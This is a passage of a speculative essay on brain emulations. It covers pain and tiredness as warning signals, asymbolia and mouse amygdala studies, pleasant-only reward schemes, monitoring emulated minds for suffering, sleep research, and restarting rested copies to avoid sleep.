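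An outside check handles both failures better. The clan could give the edited em and an unedited copy the same problems with known answers. If the unedited copy got 5% wrong and the edited one 10%, the testers would need to give each about 435 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes a problem, that is 72 hours of work for each, which ems running a thousand times faster than people would finish in just over four minutes. An edited em that scores as well as its unedited copy also has some reason to believe that a lingering alarm is false.

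But the checkers also need sound judgement. If every member of a clan has adopted the edit, they will all tend to overlook the same mistakes, so the clan has to keep some members unedited or hire testers from another clan. Outsiders have their own interests, so an employer, for example, might record a worker's new reluctance to work overtime as a fault and ask the clan to undo the edit.

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares pain with a firm's fear of bankruptcy. A firm's managers can use any internal measures they like, even misleading ones, but the firm fails if it loses enough money. Bankruptcy is a check they can't ignore, but it tells them little about what they did wrong, because it is a single piece of feedback on millions or billions of decisions. The essay suggests that the painfulness of pain similarly constrains a person's faster, more sophisticated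 learning. For example, a runner who has persuaded himself that his ankle is fine still feels pain when he puts weight on it.

Pain works as a monitor for the runner because the nociceptors in his ankle don't depend on what he believes. An em could do the same by putting its fault detector in a small program that no edit to its mind can reach. The em would still feel the alarm, but the detector would check its mind from outside. The clan would also need authority to act on the result, since an overconfident em could feel the alarm, read its test scores and still refuse to revert to an earlier version. It would be safer for the em to agree to the tests, and to who may revert it, before anyone makes the edit.

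## Whether warning signals would have to feel bad

A fault detector could warn an em with a message or with pain. Using pain makes sense only if the em would act on it but ignore a message. That depends on whether the information in pain can exist without the unpleasantness and, if so, whether it still protects anyone.

### Feeling pain without minding it

A few people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, which is called pain asymbolia. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. In an early case from 1928, Schilder and Stengel examined a woman who could tell sharp objects from dull ones all over her body but didn't recognise painful ones as unpleasant. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to avoid being pricked, pinched or struck.

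The best-known study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), described six patients with damage to one side of the brain. In all six, the damage included the insula, a fold of cortex that handles signals from the body. Gerrans (2024) quotes the findings in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*. The patients didn't withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body and showed either no emotion or the wrong one. They didn't react to threatening gestures, and five didn't react to spoken threats. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut the connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion.

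If that is right, the patients kept the information that pain carries but lost its unpleasantness and the ability to learn from it. But the evidence is thin. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier's team tested these patients soon after their strokes, that the damage often spread beyond the insula, and that no study had replicated the finding. The patient it describes had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain, yet pain still affected him emotionally. Other people with insula damage have become more sensitive to pain. So an editor couldn't count on producing asymbolia by deleting an em's insula.

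It is also hard to tell what the patients felt. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) answer two critics, Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind, who doubt that asymbolics feel pain at all. Many patients had trouble with language, and two in a 1948 report said that a pinprick didn't hurt even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein reply that some patients without language problems do call their experience pain, and that anyone who never does may have a different condition. They add that morphine often has a similar effect. Patients say the pain is still there but no longer moves them, although these reports come from people who are "very, very high on morphine". According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, this happens when patients get the drug after the pain has started, while those who get it beforehand report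 no pain.

Philosophers also disagree about what asymbolics have lost. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein (2015) argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On his view, they can still detect damage to their bodies through pain, but the damage no longer matters to them. Their indifference to threats supports this view, because someone who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still flinch at a raised fist. But brain damage that disconnected sight, hearing and touch from the limbic system could also explain the indifference. Asymbolics could also have lost both, if pain stops being unpleasant because they no longer care about their bodies.

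If asymbolia removes only unpleasantness, an em with the same change might calmly note each fault and repair it, but if Klein is right, the em might not care whether its data became corrupted or a thief copied its file. Gerrans gives another reason to doubt that unpleasantness is a separate part that could be edited out. The brain activity that best matches distress is in the front of the insula, but the damage in asymbolia is towards the back. He concludes that the sensory and emotional sides of pain depend on each other more than the simple account implies.

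### Silencing pain cells in mice

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, used miniature head-mounted microscopes to record neurons in the basolateral amygdala of nine mice. They pricked each mouse's hind paw or put hot or cold liquid on it. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these painful stimuli. About 6% responded to them but not to the other unpleasant stimuli, such as a bad smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise and an electric shock.

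To find out what the pain-responsive cells do, the researchers used a genetic method that marks neurons active at a chosen time. They pricked the mice to mark the cells, then later silenced only the marked ones with a drug. The mice still noticed a pin and pulled the paw away as before, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and tried less hard to escape.

The researchers also put mice on a track for an hour, with one end painfully cold and the other painfully hot. Mice whose cells were working soon learned to avoid both ends, while mice with silenced cells went there more often and stayed longer. Silencing the cells didn't change how the mice behaved in a test of anxiety or make them less keen on sugar water, so it hadn't dulled all their feelings.

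Mice can't report whether pain feels bad, so Corder and colleagues inferred unpleasantness from escape and avoidance. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that detecting harm can be separated from the drive to escape it than that detecting it can be separated from feeling bad. The experiment also suggests that it would be hard to remove the unpleasantness of pain from an emulated mind and keep the protection, because the mice with silenced neurons could detect the heat but lingered in it.

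Silencing the cells looks more attractive when pain is no longer a useful warning. After a nerve injury, a light touch activated almost four times as many of the pain-responsive cells in mice as before, and the mice reacted as if it hurt. The researchers marked the cells that responded to touch in injured mice and then silenced them. The mice still had oversensitive reflexes but made far less effort to escape. Someone with chronic nerve pain might want the same edit after becoming an em.

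Later work has generally supported the split. The 2025 review *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes these amygdala cells as turning the detection of damage into an emotional response. In July 2026, *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* reported a similar division in the thalamus of mice with a painful disorder of a facial nerve. One group of neurons handled the detection of pain, and another, which became active later, handled the anxiety that came with it.

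We can be less sure that the result applies to people. According to *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain*, after surgeons removed the amygdala and nearby tissue of a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy, he didn't find even the strongest heat in a test painful. But the patient with extensive damage on both sides of the brain had also lost much of his amygdala, and he still minded pain. So silencing the same cells in a scanned human brain might do much less than it did in mice.

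### An alarm with an off switch

Paul Brand, a doctor who treated people with leprosy, spent years trying to give his patients a substitute for pain. Leprosy can kill the nerves that signal damage, so patients injure their hands and feet without noticing. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* recounts, from Brand's book *The Gift of Pain*, how his team developed gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm would come later. The team then added electric shocks. Patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something dangerous and back on afterwards.

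In this one doctor's account, which was not a controlled trial, the two failures had different causes. The first warnings didn't bother the patients enough. The shocks did, but the patients could switch them off. An em that controls its own alarm is in the same position. Suppose it would gain 5 units from a risky job and the alarm would cause it 8 units of discomfort. It won't take the job if the alarm stays on. If it can turn the alarm off without penalty, it will do so and take the job. Making the alarm ten times more painful only gives the em a stronger reason to turn it off.

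An unpleasant warning signal can protect an em only if the em can't turn it off too easily. The em's clan could control the switch, or the em could control it with a delay. If a request to silence the signal took effect after one subjective day, the em could still turn off a false alarm, but not on impulse in the middle of a job. An employer who controlled the switch could use the signal as a threat.

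Another solution is to make the alarm stop the job automatically. A machine that cuts its own power when a guard opens doesn't need to hurt the operator. An em's hardware could similarly block any edit that lacks a recent backup, and no one would need to feel anything. This works well for dangers that someone has foreseen and can define. But an automatic stop prevents the action, whereas pain usually discourages it and leaves the person able to go ahead. People put up with a vaccination needle, and a few have cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. An automatic stop would prevent both unless its designers had thought of the exception.

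*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that pain has to hurt because human planning is unreliable. It uses a thought experiment by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a creature that enjoys running across burning sand because it plans to reach water on the other side. If there were no water, the creature might go on enjoying the run until it was crippled, because unlike the runner with the bad ankle, it would feel nothing that contradicted its plan.

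That is a good argument for a signal that the plan can't override, but it doesn't show how unpleasant the signal has to be or how long it must last. The essay mentions an Italian family, the Marsilis, whose members feel pain only briefly because of a mutation. They break bones and collect scars, but they avoid the worst injuries suffered by people who feel no pain at all. Brief pain apparently provides much of the protection, so an editor might shorten an em's pain before trying to abolish it.

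### Signals that are all pleasant

The philosopher David Pearce goes further, proposing that future minds respond to "gradients of well-being", experiences that vary in how pleasant they are but never become unpleasant. Damage would make an em less happy, and repairing it would restore the em's happiness. A commenter on *True Em Grit* hoped for something similar, with specially designed rewards replacing most punishments.

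A simple calculation shows what the proposal would and wouldn't change. Suppose an em receives a reward r at every step of an endless life and values each step at 0.9 times the one before. The total is

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

Suppose careful work gives a signal of −1 per step, careless work gives −3, and stopping gives 0. An editor who wants every signal to be positive adds 5 to the signal for each step of work.

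| Choice | Reward per step | Total | Reward per step after adding 5 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | −1 | −10 | 4 | 40 |
| Careless work | −3 | −30 | 2 | 20 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Careful work still beats careless work by 20, so the em has as much reason to be careful as before. But stopping, which used to be the best choice, is now the worst.

Brian Tomasik, whom *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes at length, shows that adding a constant to every reward leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged if its life has a fixed length, because every plan gets the same bonus. But ems can end, retire or make a job last longer, so their lives don't have a fixed length. Suppose a spur can finish its task in five steps or stretch it to ten, and each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before. At −1 per step, the totals are −4.1 and −6.5, so finishing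 early is better. Adding 5 to each reward raises it to 4 per step and the totals to 16.4 and 26.1, so taking ten steps is better.

The editor can fix this by making retirement pleasant too. If a retired em gets 5 per step, retirement is worth 50, which restores the original order of retirement first, careful work second and careless work last. The spur again prefers to finish in five steps. Retirement to a slow speed might provide such a retirement, if the spur values each slow moment as much as a fast one. A spur that ends has no later steps in which to receive anything, so its editor would have to reward it in advance, perhaps through pleasure at the prospect of finishing.

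The change would be useful to a clan that wants its long-lived ems to carry on. An em that gets −10 from work and 0 from stopping will stop if it can, so selection would favour ems that value staying alive. But selection could produce such ems without making their lives pleasant. If a fear of death made stopping worth −50, an em would keep working at −10. Either change would prevent it from quitting, so Pearce's version is likely to be adopted only if it takes fewer resources or someone insists on it.

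### Whether less pleasant would feel bad

Moving the numbers above zero may not make an em happier. Tomasik notes that a computer stores a negative number as a string of ones and zeros, like any other number. It would be absurd if happiness depended on which string a programmer had chosen. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who says that a robot whose behavior hadn't changed would still yell for help when injured, so its pain seems to remain.

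Tomasik suggests instead that a bad experience is one that an agent tries to escape and avoid in future. He admits the test is unclear, because an agent balancing a pole behaves the same way whether it is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. By this test, Pearce's ems might still suffer, since an em that drops from 8 units of wellbeing to 6 because its memory is failing will try to get back to 8. Hyvärinen's definition of suffering as frustration also implies that they might suffer, because an em that expected 8 would be frustrated at 6.

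Expectations would probably matter because any useful scale of feeling has limits. Suppose an em can tell only ten levels of wellbeing apart. If the scale covers balances from 0 to 1,000 prepaid hours, each level spans 100 hours, and an em with 40 hours left wouldn't feel the loss of ten. If the scale covers 30 to 50 hours, each level spans two hours, and the em would feel the loss at once. An editor who wanted a sensitive signal would move the scale as the em's circumstances changed, so an em that grew rich would soon feel much as it did before.

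This resetting is bad for an em whose scale runs from misery to joy, because new wealth would bring it only temporary relief. It is less of a problem for Pearce's proposal. Resetting changes which events feel like a 6 and which feel like an 8, but both could still be pleasant. People can feel less pleasure without feeling pain, as when an excellent dinner follows a slightly better one. It is much less certain that an em could still feel good after a drop large enough to make it abandon a profitable job, and no one has tested this.

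Readers of another Overcoming Bias thread argued about emergencies, the hardest case. One pointed out that an animal running from a bear has to value the next few seconds above everything else. He thought extreme exertion therefore produces euphoria, and that animals need an equally strong aversion to keep them from running themselves to death for pleasure. Another asked why the euphoria couldn't depend on there being a bear. The first reader said that this might require redesigning much of the animal's physiology. That objection has less force for ems, which wouldn't need to protect muscles or a blood supply. They would still need a signal that was strong in a real emergency and hard to set off for fun.

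### Frustrated ems and happy pigs

Selection might keep ems unhappy even if pleasant signals worked as warnings. A reader of *True Em Grit* argued that selection would shape ems to want whatever helped them make more copies. The number of ems would grow until the available resources could support no more. Most attempts to make further copies would then have to fail, so ems would mostly not get what they wanted, whether that was computing power, atoms or sunlight.

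Another reader replied with an analogy to pigs. Farmers could breed pigs until raising one more would cost as much as it is worth, and every pig could still be happy. A full market therefore doesn't imply that the pigs' goals are frustrated. The first reader answered that farmers decide how many offspring pigs have, and breed them for cheap meat. Ems would make choices that affected how many copies they left, so selection would act on what they wanted.

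The pig example shows that the inhabitants of a full world needn't be frustrated. The original argument also assumes that selection would make ems want copies, but it could instead make them want things that lead to copies. Humans evolved to leave descendants, but many want sex and use contraception, and they can be satisfied without having a child. An em might similarly want to do excellent work. If employers usually copied ems that did good work, selection would favour that desire, and the em could satisfy it every day even if it was never copied again.

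Happy pigs are possible, but a farmer who breeds for cheap meat has no reason to breed out misery that doesn't affect the price. Likewise, an employer who copies whichever spur finishes first has no reason to remove a worker's distress unless it slows the work.

The frustration argument is most plausible for long-lived ems that pay for their own copies and want as many as possible. If each wanted ten copies and there was room for only one each, nine out of ten wishes would go unmet. Even these ems might not be constantly distressed, because they would learn to expect about one copy. The pig argument fits spurs better, since someone else decides whether to copy them. Whether spurs are happy depends on what that person selects for.

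### Watching for suffering

Philosophers have proposed a safeguard that wouldn't rely on employers' preferences. Their "Access, Monitor, Prevent" plan would permit advanced digital minds only if people can work out what those minds experience. Operators would then monitor each mind's internal states and prevent any that have the functional markers of suffering. These markers include what the mind reports, how it behaves and the patterns of activity that accompany suffering in human brains.

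The first step depends on an argument about turning a person into an em gradually, through a series of changes that each replace no more than a tenth of the system and leave its functioning the same. If the em at the end had very different experiences, at least one of these changes would have to alter experience greatly. Engineers could repeatedly undo and redo that change, and the subject's experience of an apple might flip between red and green. But the subject would keep saying that nothing had happened, because its functioning had not changed. The proposers find it implausible that a rational mind could miss such a change, so they conclude that the em's experiences, if it has any, are similar to the person's.

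The "if" allows for Caplan's view that ems feel nothing, in which case monitoring would protect no one. If ems do feel, the plan suits faithful copies well but is much harder to apply to edited ones. Deleting an em's pain system would break the chain of small changes that preserve its functioning, and that chain is the reason for thinking that anyone can tell what the em feels. Under the strict version of the plan, operators could keep an em away from painful situations but couldn't remove its capacity for pain.

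The proposers consider several ways to relax this rule. Operators could accept ems that match a person on a drug such as morphine, since the person can report what it is like. They could also allow small edits one at a time, checking each before adding the next. An editor might compress the scale, so that the worst stimulus caused only mild pain, or shift it until every signal was pleasant. Shifting the scale is close to what Pearce wants, but it has the problem that Tomasik and Schubert raised, because a monitor that judged an em by its behaviour might see the same efforts to escape and calls for help.

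Markers of suffering can also disagree. People who have had a lobotomy for chronic pain say they are no longer troubled by it, but according to Gerrans their automatic reactions to painful stimuli are intact and often exaggerated. A monitor that detected flinching would count both these people and Corder's silenced mice as suffering. One that detected attempts to escape would probably not count the mice. Brain activity may be a better guide, since Corder and colleagues could tell painful stimuli from other unpleasant ones by the pattern of firing. But the share of pain-responsive cells that became active was only moderately correlated with how vigorously a mouse tried to escape (0.33 to 0.58, depending on the group of mice). Monitors could read every cell in an em, but someone would still have to work out which patterns indicate suffering.

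A strict monitor would also prevent useful pain. If it stepped in whenever an alarm started to hurt, the em could ignore the alarm, as Brand's patients did. The proposers suggest a possible exception for suffering that benefits both the em and others, provided the em's life is worthwhile. A brief pain that stopped an em from accepting a stranger's edit could meet those conditions. Years of pain about a low bank balance probably couldn't, especially if the em had no way to earn more.

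## Sleep and rest

Tiredness is another unpleasant signal, and an employer would have a strong motive to remove it, because an em that sleeps eight hours a day has to pay for computing while it does no work. Whether an em could safely stop sleeping depends on what sleep does, and biologists have proposed several functions. Some concern living tissue, which an em lacks. Others concern learning, and an em might still need sleep for these because a copied brain would go on learning as the original did.

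The need for sleep is different from the pressure to sleep. The need is for whatever sleep does for the brain, while the pressure is the growing urge to lie down and close one's eyes. Caffeine reduces the pressure by blocking the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking, but it doesn't do what sleep does. An em might have the opposite problem and grow sleepy every night without needing everything sleep does for a person.

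### Washing the brain

The best-known proposal is that sleep washes waste out of the brain. Xie and colleagues reported in 2013 that the spaces between a mouse's brain cells are 60% larger during sleep or anaesthesia, according to the abstract in Science in the Classroom's *Deep clean your brain in one easy step*. They concluded that more fluid passes through these spaces and removes waste faster, including beta-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. According to *Theoretical analysis of wake/sleep changes in brain solute transport*, nearly ten times as much of an injected tracer entered the brain during sleep, and beta-amyloid cleared twice as fast. *The new science of sleep* describes one explanation, which is that the brain's noradrenaline level falls during sleep and this lets the spaces expand.

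Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first measured how fast a dye moved through the brains of male mice by bleaching a small patch and timing how long unbleached dye took to move in. The speed was about the same in waking, sleeping and sedated mice. They then injected a smaller dye deep in the brain and measured how much reached the frontal cortex. When the concentration there peaked, two to three hours later, 70% to 80% of the expected dye had cleared in awake mice given saline, compared with about half in sleeping or anaesthetised mice. Brain slices taken three and five hours after the injection showed the same pattern.

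Miao and colleagues also reinterpreted the 2013 result. The amount of dye in tissue depends on how fast the dye enters and how fast it leaves, so a sleeping brain could contain more dye because less was leaving.

Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, collected reactions to the study. Benjamin Plog and Jonathan Kipnis objected that the injections were large enough to distort the tissue, that the slices had no baseline measurement, and that the team had excluded recordings that fitted its theoretical curves poorly. Two other researchers noted that the brain also breaks down proteins and carries them into the blood, so a small dye may not show how the brain clears them. But another group said it had already found that tracers drain faster from the fluid around the brain in awake mice. Franks and Wisden, who led the study, answered a published critique of it in *Reply to: A curious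 concept of CNS clearance* (2025).

Sleep probably changes how fluid moves in the human brain, but studies of people haven't settled how much waste this removes. *Sleep Alters the Velocity of Physiological Brain Pulsations in Humans* reports that fluid flowed through brain tissue 21% faster during sleep. But *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network* describes a small study in which sleep deprivation seemed to make people produce more beta-amyloid without significantly changing how fast they cleared it. Jurgen Claassen told Alzforum that his group had found no extra beta-amyloid in Dutch harbour pilots after about 20 years of badly disrupted sleep.

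An em wouldn't need this kind of cleaning, whichever side is right, since it produces no beta-amyloid unless someone programs it to. If the protein had damaged the original brain before the scan, the em would inherit the damage, and sleep wouldn't repair it. The builders would still have to model the nightly fall in noradrenaline, because noradrenaline is also a neuromodulator.

### Sleep pressure in a fly

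Sleep may also protect cells from damage caused by their own energy production. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, pass electrons along a chain of proteins to make a fuel called ATP. If more electrons enter the chain than the cell needs to make ATP, some leak out and form reactive oxygen, which damages fats in the cell's membranes.

*Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) traced sleep pressure in fruit flies to electrons leaking from mitochondria in a small group of neurons that put the fly to sleep. These neurons are quiet while the fly is awake, so they use little fuel even though the fly is eating. Electrons then build up in their mitochondria and leak, which leads to damaged fats in the cell. A protein attached to one of the neurons' ion channels reacts to the damaged fats, and the neurons become more excitable. When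 they fire enough, the fly falls asleep.

The researchers kept flies awake for 12 hours overnight and compared gene activity in their brains with that in the brains of rested flies. In the sleep-control neurons, 122 genes had changed activity, and almost all of those that had become more active were involved in making ATP. A combined analysis of 12,850 other brain cells didn't show this pattern. The sleep-control neurons also contained about 1.2 times as much ATP after the sleepless night, as expected if they had unused fuel.

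Sarnataro and colleagues then altered the mitochondria in the sleep-control neurons. Breaking the mitochondria into fragments made flies sleep less and stopped them making up for lost sleep. Fusing the mitochondria together made flies sleep more. The same changes in two other types of neuron had no effect on sleep. The researchers also gave the sleep-control neurons a pump that used light to power ATP production, which left the neurons with even more electrons than they needed. Switching on the light sent the flies to sleep.

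This is good evidence that a few cells can set the pressure to sleep, at least in flies. It is weaker evidence about the need for sleep, because a fly made less sleepy may still suffer from the lost sleep. Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that sleep may be an unavoidable result of using oxygen for energy. For mammals, their main evidence is a correlation between how long a species sleeps and how much oxygen it uses relative to its weight.

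An em has no mitochondria, but if human sleep works in a similar way, a faithful copy would still get sleepy. Its sleep-control neurons have to fire as the original's would after a long day, so the model needs some quantity that rises while the em is awake and falls while it sleeps. The builders could replace all the chemistry with a single number, and the em would still get sleepy at its usual bedtime even though nothing in it had been damaged.

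An editor could stop the yawning by holding that number down. This might be one of the easier edits to a drive, because the editor wouldn't have to connect the urge to a new need, as they would to redirect hunger. It would be safe only if the em didn't need sleep for anything else.

### Synapses and memories

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that during sleep the brain weakens many of its synapses, the connections between neurons, while preserving the differences in strength that hold memories. On their account, the brain needs this because learning while awake strengthens more synapses than it weakens. Stronger synapses need more energy and space, and if they all keep growing, the brain has less room to learn and more trouble distinguishing important signals from noise.

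Ems would have only some of these problems. A computer needs no more memory to store a strong connection than a weak one, so weakening connections would save no space. But a faithful copy would use the same learning rules as the original brain, so its synapses would strengthen in the same way. If waking raised their average strength by 10% a day and nothing reduced it, the average would almost double in a week (1.1⁷ = 1.95). The em might start to have seizures, or just find it harder to learn.

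A program could multiply every synapse's strength by 0.91 at the end of each day, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to emulate eight hours of sleep. But this would weaken every memory by the same proportion, including those that sleep might have protected. Avoiding that would require knowing which synapses a sleeping brain spares, and why. It is also uncertain how much of the need for sleep comes from the need to weaken synapses. Sarnataro and colleagues note that changes in synapses after long waking could be either a cause or a consequence of the need to sleep.

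The brain also seems to use sleep to store memories. When a rat sleeps after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for new memories, often fire in the same order as during the run. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the rest of the brain store what the hippocampus has recorded without overwriting existing knowledge.

Artificial neural networks have no metabolism, so they can be used to test whether something like sleep is useful without one. A network that learns one task and then a second often loses the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2022 Timothy Tadros and colleagues gave networks a sleep-like phase after training on a new task. They fed each network noise, let its units fire spontaneously, and adjusted the connections between them according to which units fired together. The networks recovered some of their ability on earlier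 tasks without seeing the old examples again.

An em without metabolism could therefore still need time offline. But the experiment also shows that the useful part of sleep can be much simpler than a night of human sleep, and engineers have other ways to prevent forgetting, such as mixing old examples into new training. If researchers found out which part of sleep protects an em's memories, they might run that part alone. So far the evidence comes from networks far simpler than a brain, which were tested on remembering how to classify pictures, not on personal memories.

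Until someone works out such a substitute, an em that has to keep what it learns should probably sleep. If it ran 100 times faster asleep than at work, eight hours of sleep would last less than five minutes for its colleagues. The computing bill would be the same as for sleeping at working speed.

### Sleeping less

Some people need much less sleep than others and seem healthy. An em that sleeps for eight hours in 24 uses 1.5 hours of computing for each hour it is awake (24 / 16). One that sleeps for six uses 1.33 (24 / 18), which is 11% less. That is a large saving for an em on a subsistence wage, and employers could get it without editing any minds, by including short sleepers among the few people they choose to copy.

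Geneticists have linked natural short sleep to mutations in several genes. In 2025 researchers reported that a person who sleeps unusually little has a mutation in SIK3, a gene already known to affect sleep. Mice with the same mutation slept about half an hour less a day than other mice. If an em slept seven and a half hours instead of eight, its computing would cost 3% less per waking hour. Choosing a founder who already sleeps six hours would save much more.

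Short sleepers show that not every human brain needs eight hours of sleep. They still sleep, but their brains may complete the necessary processes faster or need less of them. If an editor made an ordinary em wake after six hours, those processes might be left unfinished. The em might not notice, since people who sleep too little for weeks often underestimate how badly they are performing.

### A rested copy for every shift

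Hanson proposes a way to avoid sleep that would work whatever sleep is for. An employer would restart workers from a saved state, as one of Shulman's superorganisms would. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* illustrates this with a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember patients from one day to the next. The surgeon sleeps for one full night, which is the only sleep anyone needs, and the employer saves a copy in the morning. When a working copy gets tired, it finishes its current operation. The employer then deletes it, and the saved copy takes the next patient.

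Restarting copies from a rested state works even if sleep is essential, because each copy ends before lack of sleep can do much harm. Computing time falls from 1.5 hours per waking hour to 1.0, so a job that takes 150 units of computing with a sleeping em takes 100 with restarted copies. Shifts can also be short. A copy deleted after six hours uses no more computing per hour than one deleted after 16, so the employer has no reason to keep a tired copy working.

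But like any em restored from a backup, the surgeon loses whatever it has learned since the backup was made, including from its mistakes. Notes help, but each new copy has to spend time reading them. An em that works 16 hours and sleeps eight uses 1.5 hours of running time per hour of work. In a 16-hour shift, a copy could spend up to five hours and 20 minutes on notes before restarting used more running time per hour of work than sleeping (16 / 10.67 = 1.5). In a four-hour shift, the limit is one hour and 20 minutes.

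Slate Star Codex also describes a variation in which one "trunk" em keeps living while a thousand copies work each day and then end. In the review, the trunk spends its days on holiday so that its copies start work cheerful. An employer could have it train instead, then sleep and supply fresh copies each morning. If the trunk did no paid work, running it would add 24 hours of computing a day, an overhead spread across its copies.

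| Arrangement | Computing hours per hour of work | What carries over to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Em sleeps 8 hours in 24 | 1.50 | Its own experience |
| Em sleeps 6 hours in 24 | 1.33 | Its own experience, if six hours is enough |
| Trunk with 3 copies | 1.50 | What the trunk learned |
| Trunk with 10 copies | 1.15 | What the trunk learned |
| Trunk with 1,000 copies | 1.0015 | What the trunk learned |
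| Same saved copy every shift | 1.00 | Nothing except notes |

The table assumes that ems work whenever they are awake and that each of the trunk's copies works for 16 hours. With more than three copies, running the trunk costs less than letting each worker sleep, and with a thousand, the cost per copy is almost zero. A big employer could therefore keep its surgeons up to date at very little cost. The copies' own experience would still be lost, except for what they told the trunk.

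Restarting suits jobs that consist of short, separate tasks, such as answering routine enquiries, checking documents or translating letters. It does not suit a therapist, a manager or a scientist in the middle of a long problem, because they need to remember their earlier work. Many other jobs change from one kind to the other as the worker gains experience. If an em that sleeps gets 1% better at its job each day, then after 41 days it does 50% more per hour, enough to make up for the time it spends asleep. The best plan would be to let one em learn and sleep until its improvement slows, then save it on a good morning and copy it.

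Every working copy except the trunk has to accept that it will end. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects ems to mind this less when many other copies of them survive.

### Six minutes in the hour

Ems would also get tired during the day. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restores it. Hanson concludes that breaks should take up about a tenth of the working day and be not much more than an hour or two apart. For this reason, he expects many em tasks, and many spurs, to last about an hour.

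The two rates do imply about a tenth, since six minutes in every 66 is 9%. But they don't explain why anyone should wait an hour. An em that rested for one minute after every ten would spend the same share of its time on breaks and average 99.5% of its full performance while working, compared with 97% if it worked for an hour at a stretch. Longer stretches make sense only if each break has some fixed cost, such as the time it takes to find one's place again. If that cost is s minutes and the em works for w minutes at a stretch, its output per minute is

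(w − 0.0005w²) / (1.1w + s)

If getting back to work takes two minutes, the best stretch of work is about 58 minutes, rising to two hours if it takes nine minutes. Hanson's interval is therefore reasonable for times in that range. The exact length matters little. When getting back to work takes two minutes, working for either half an hour or two hours at a time reduces output by less than 2%.

The rates are less certain. Hanson cites a 2009 chapter by Trougakos and Hideg on breaks during the working day, and a 2012 paper by Alvanchi and colleagues on working hours in construction. Builders' tiredness is partly physical, so a rate that fits a building site may not fit an em in a virtual office. The decline also can't stay steady for long. If performance kept falling by 0.1% a minute, someone working without a break would be at 52% of full performance after eight hours and unable to do anything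 after 16 hours and 40 minutes. People who work through the night make more mistakes, but most can still do some work. The figures are best treated as a rough guide to the first hour or two.

The general idea that the timing of breaks matters has better support. *Modeling the impact of the components of long work hours on injuries* pooled published studies of work schedules and estimated that, for the same weekly working hours, the risk of an accident depends on the length and type of shift and on how often workers rest. An accident would harm most ems less than it harms a builder, but the lapses of attention that cause accidents would also spoil ems' work.

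A spur on a one-hour task doesn't need a break because it ends before it would take one. By Hanson's figures, it averages 97% of full performance over the hour. An em that rests for six minutes after each hour of work averages 88% with breaks included, and 59% over a full day if it also sleeps for eight hours. The spur does about 65% more work than the em that rests and sleeps, for the same computing, provided that the task fits into an hour and nobody needs to remember doing it.

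## Work, sex and leisure once motives can be edited

An employer can keep replacing tired copies with rested ones, but a rested copy still has to want to do the job. A scanned person might prefer to flirt, daydream or go home. Employers could copy people who already love work or edit the motives of people who don't.

### The worker Hanson expects

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the typical em to be about as exceptional as a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist, and to be a workaholic that might work 12 hours per subjective day. He also expects ems to be gritty, conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious, married and at their best in the morning, because he thinks productive people tend to have these traits. He expects most ems to have lived for at least 50 subjective years, which he thinks makes them more trusting and less interested in excitement.

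His ems are also less afraid of death. An em that makes a copy for an afternoon's work, and lets the copy end that evening, regards the afternoon as something it chose not to remember. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, observes in his Slate Star Codex review of the book that this attitude can spread without being correct, because at least some ems will hold it, volunteer for short jobs and outcompete the others.

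Most of these traits already exist in some people, so employers could get them by choosing whom to copy. Hanson also expects edits, and supposes that about a thousand useful ones will exist by the time wages fall close to subsistence. On Overcoming Bias, a reader worried that a hundred founders would be too narrow a base for a whole economy. The reply, apparently Hanson's, was that a thousand people, with a thousand ways to train and edit them (a million kinds of worker), should be plenty.

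Hanson thinks the brain's complexity will limit how far edits can go. He expects emulated minds to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting more readily than any major human capacity. He thinks the features that last longest will include those that support social life and those that people share with most mammals.

| Trait | What choosing whom to copy could do | What an edit could add |
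|---|---|---|
| High ability | Nearly everything, since clans start from the ablest people alive | Perhaps a larger brain region for a particular job |
| Love of work | A great deal, since workaholics already exist | Longer concentration on dull tasks |
| Little fear of ending | A great deal, if some people already see copies as themselves | Less fear in those who don't |
| Low sexual desire | Something, though it may conflict with a preference for married people | An effect like castration, perhaps with an off switch |

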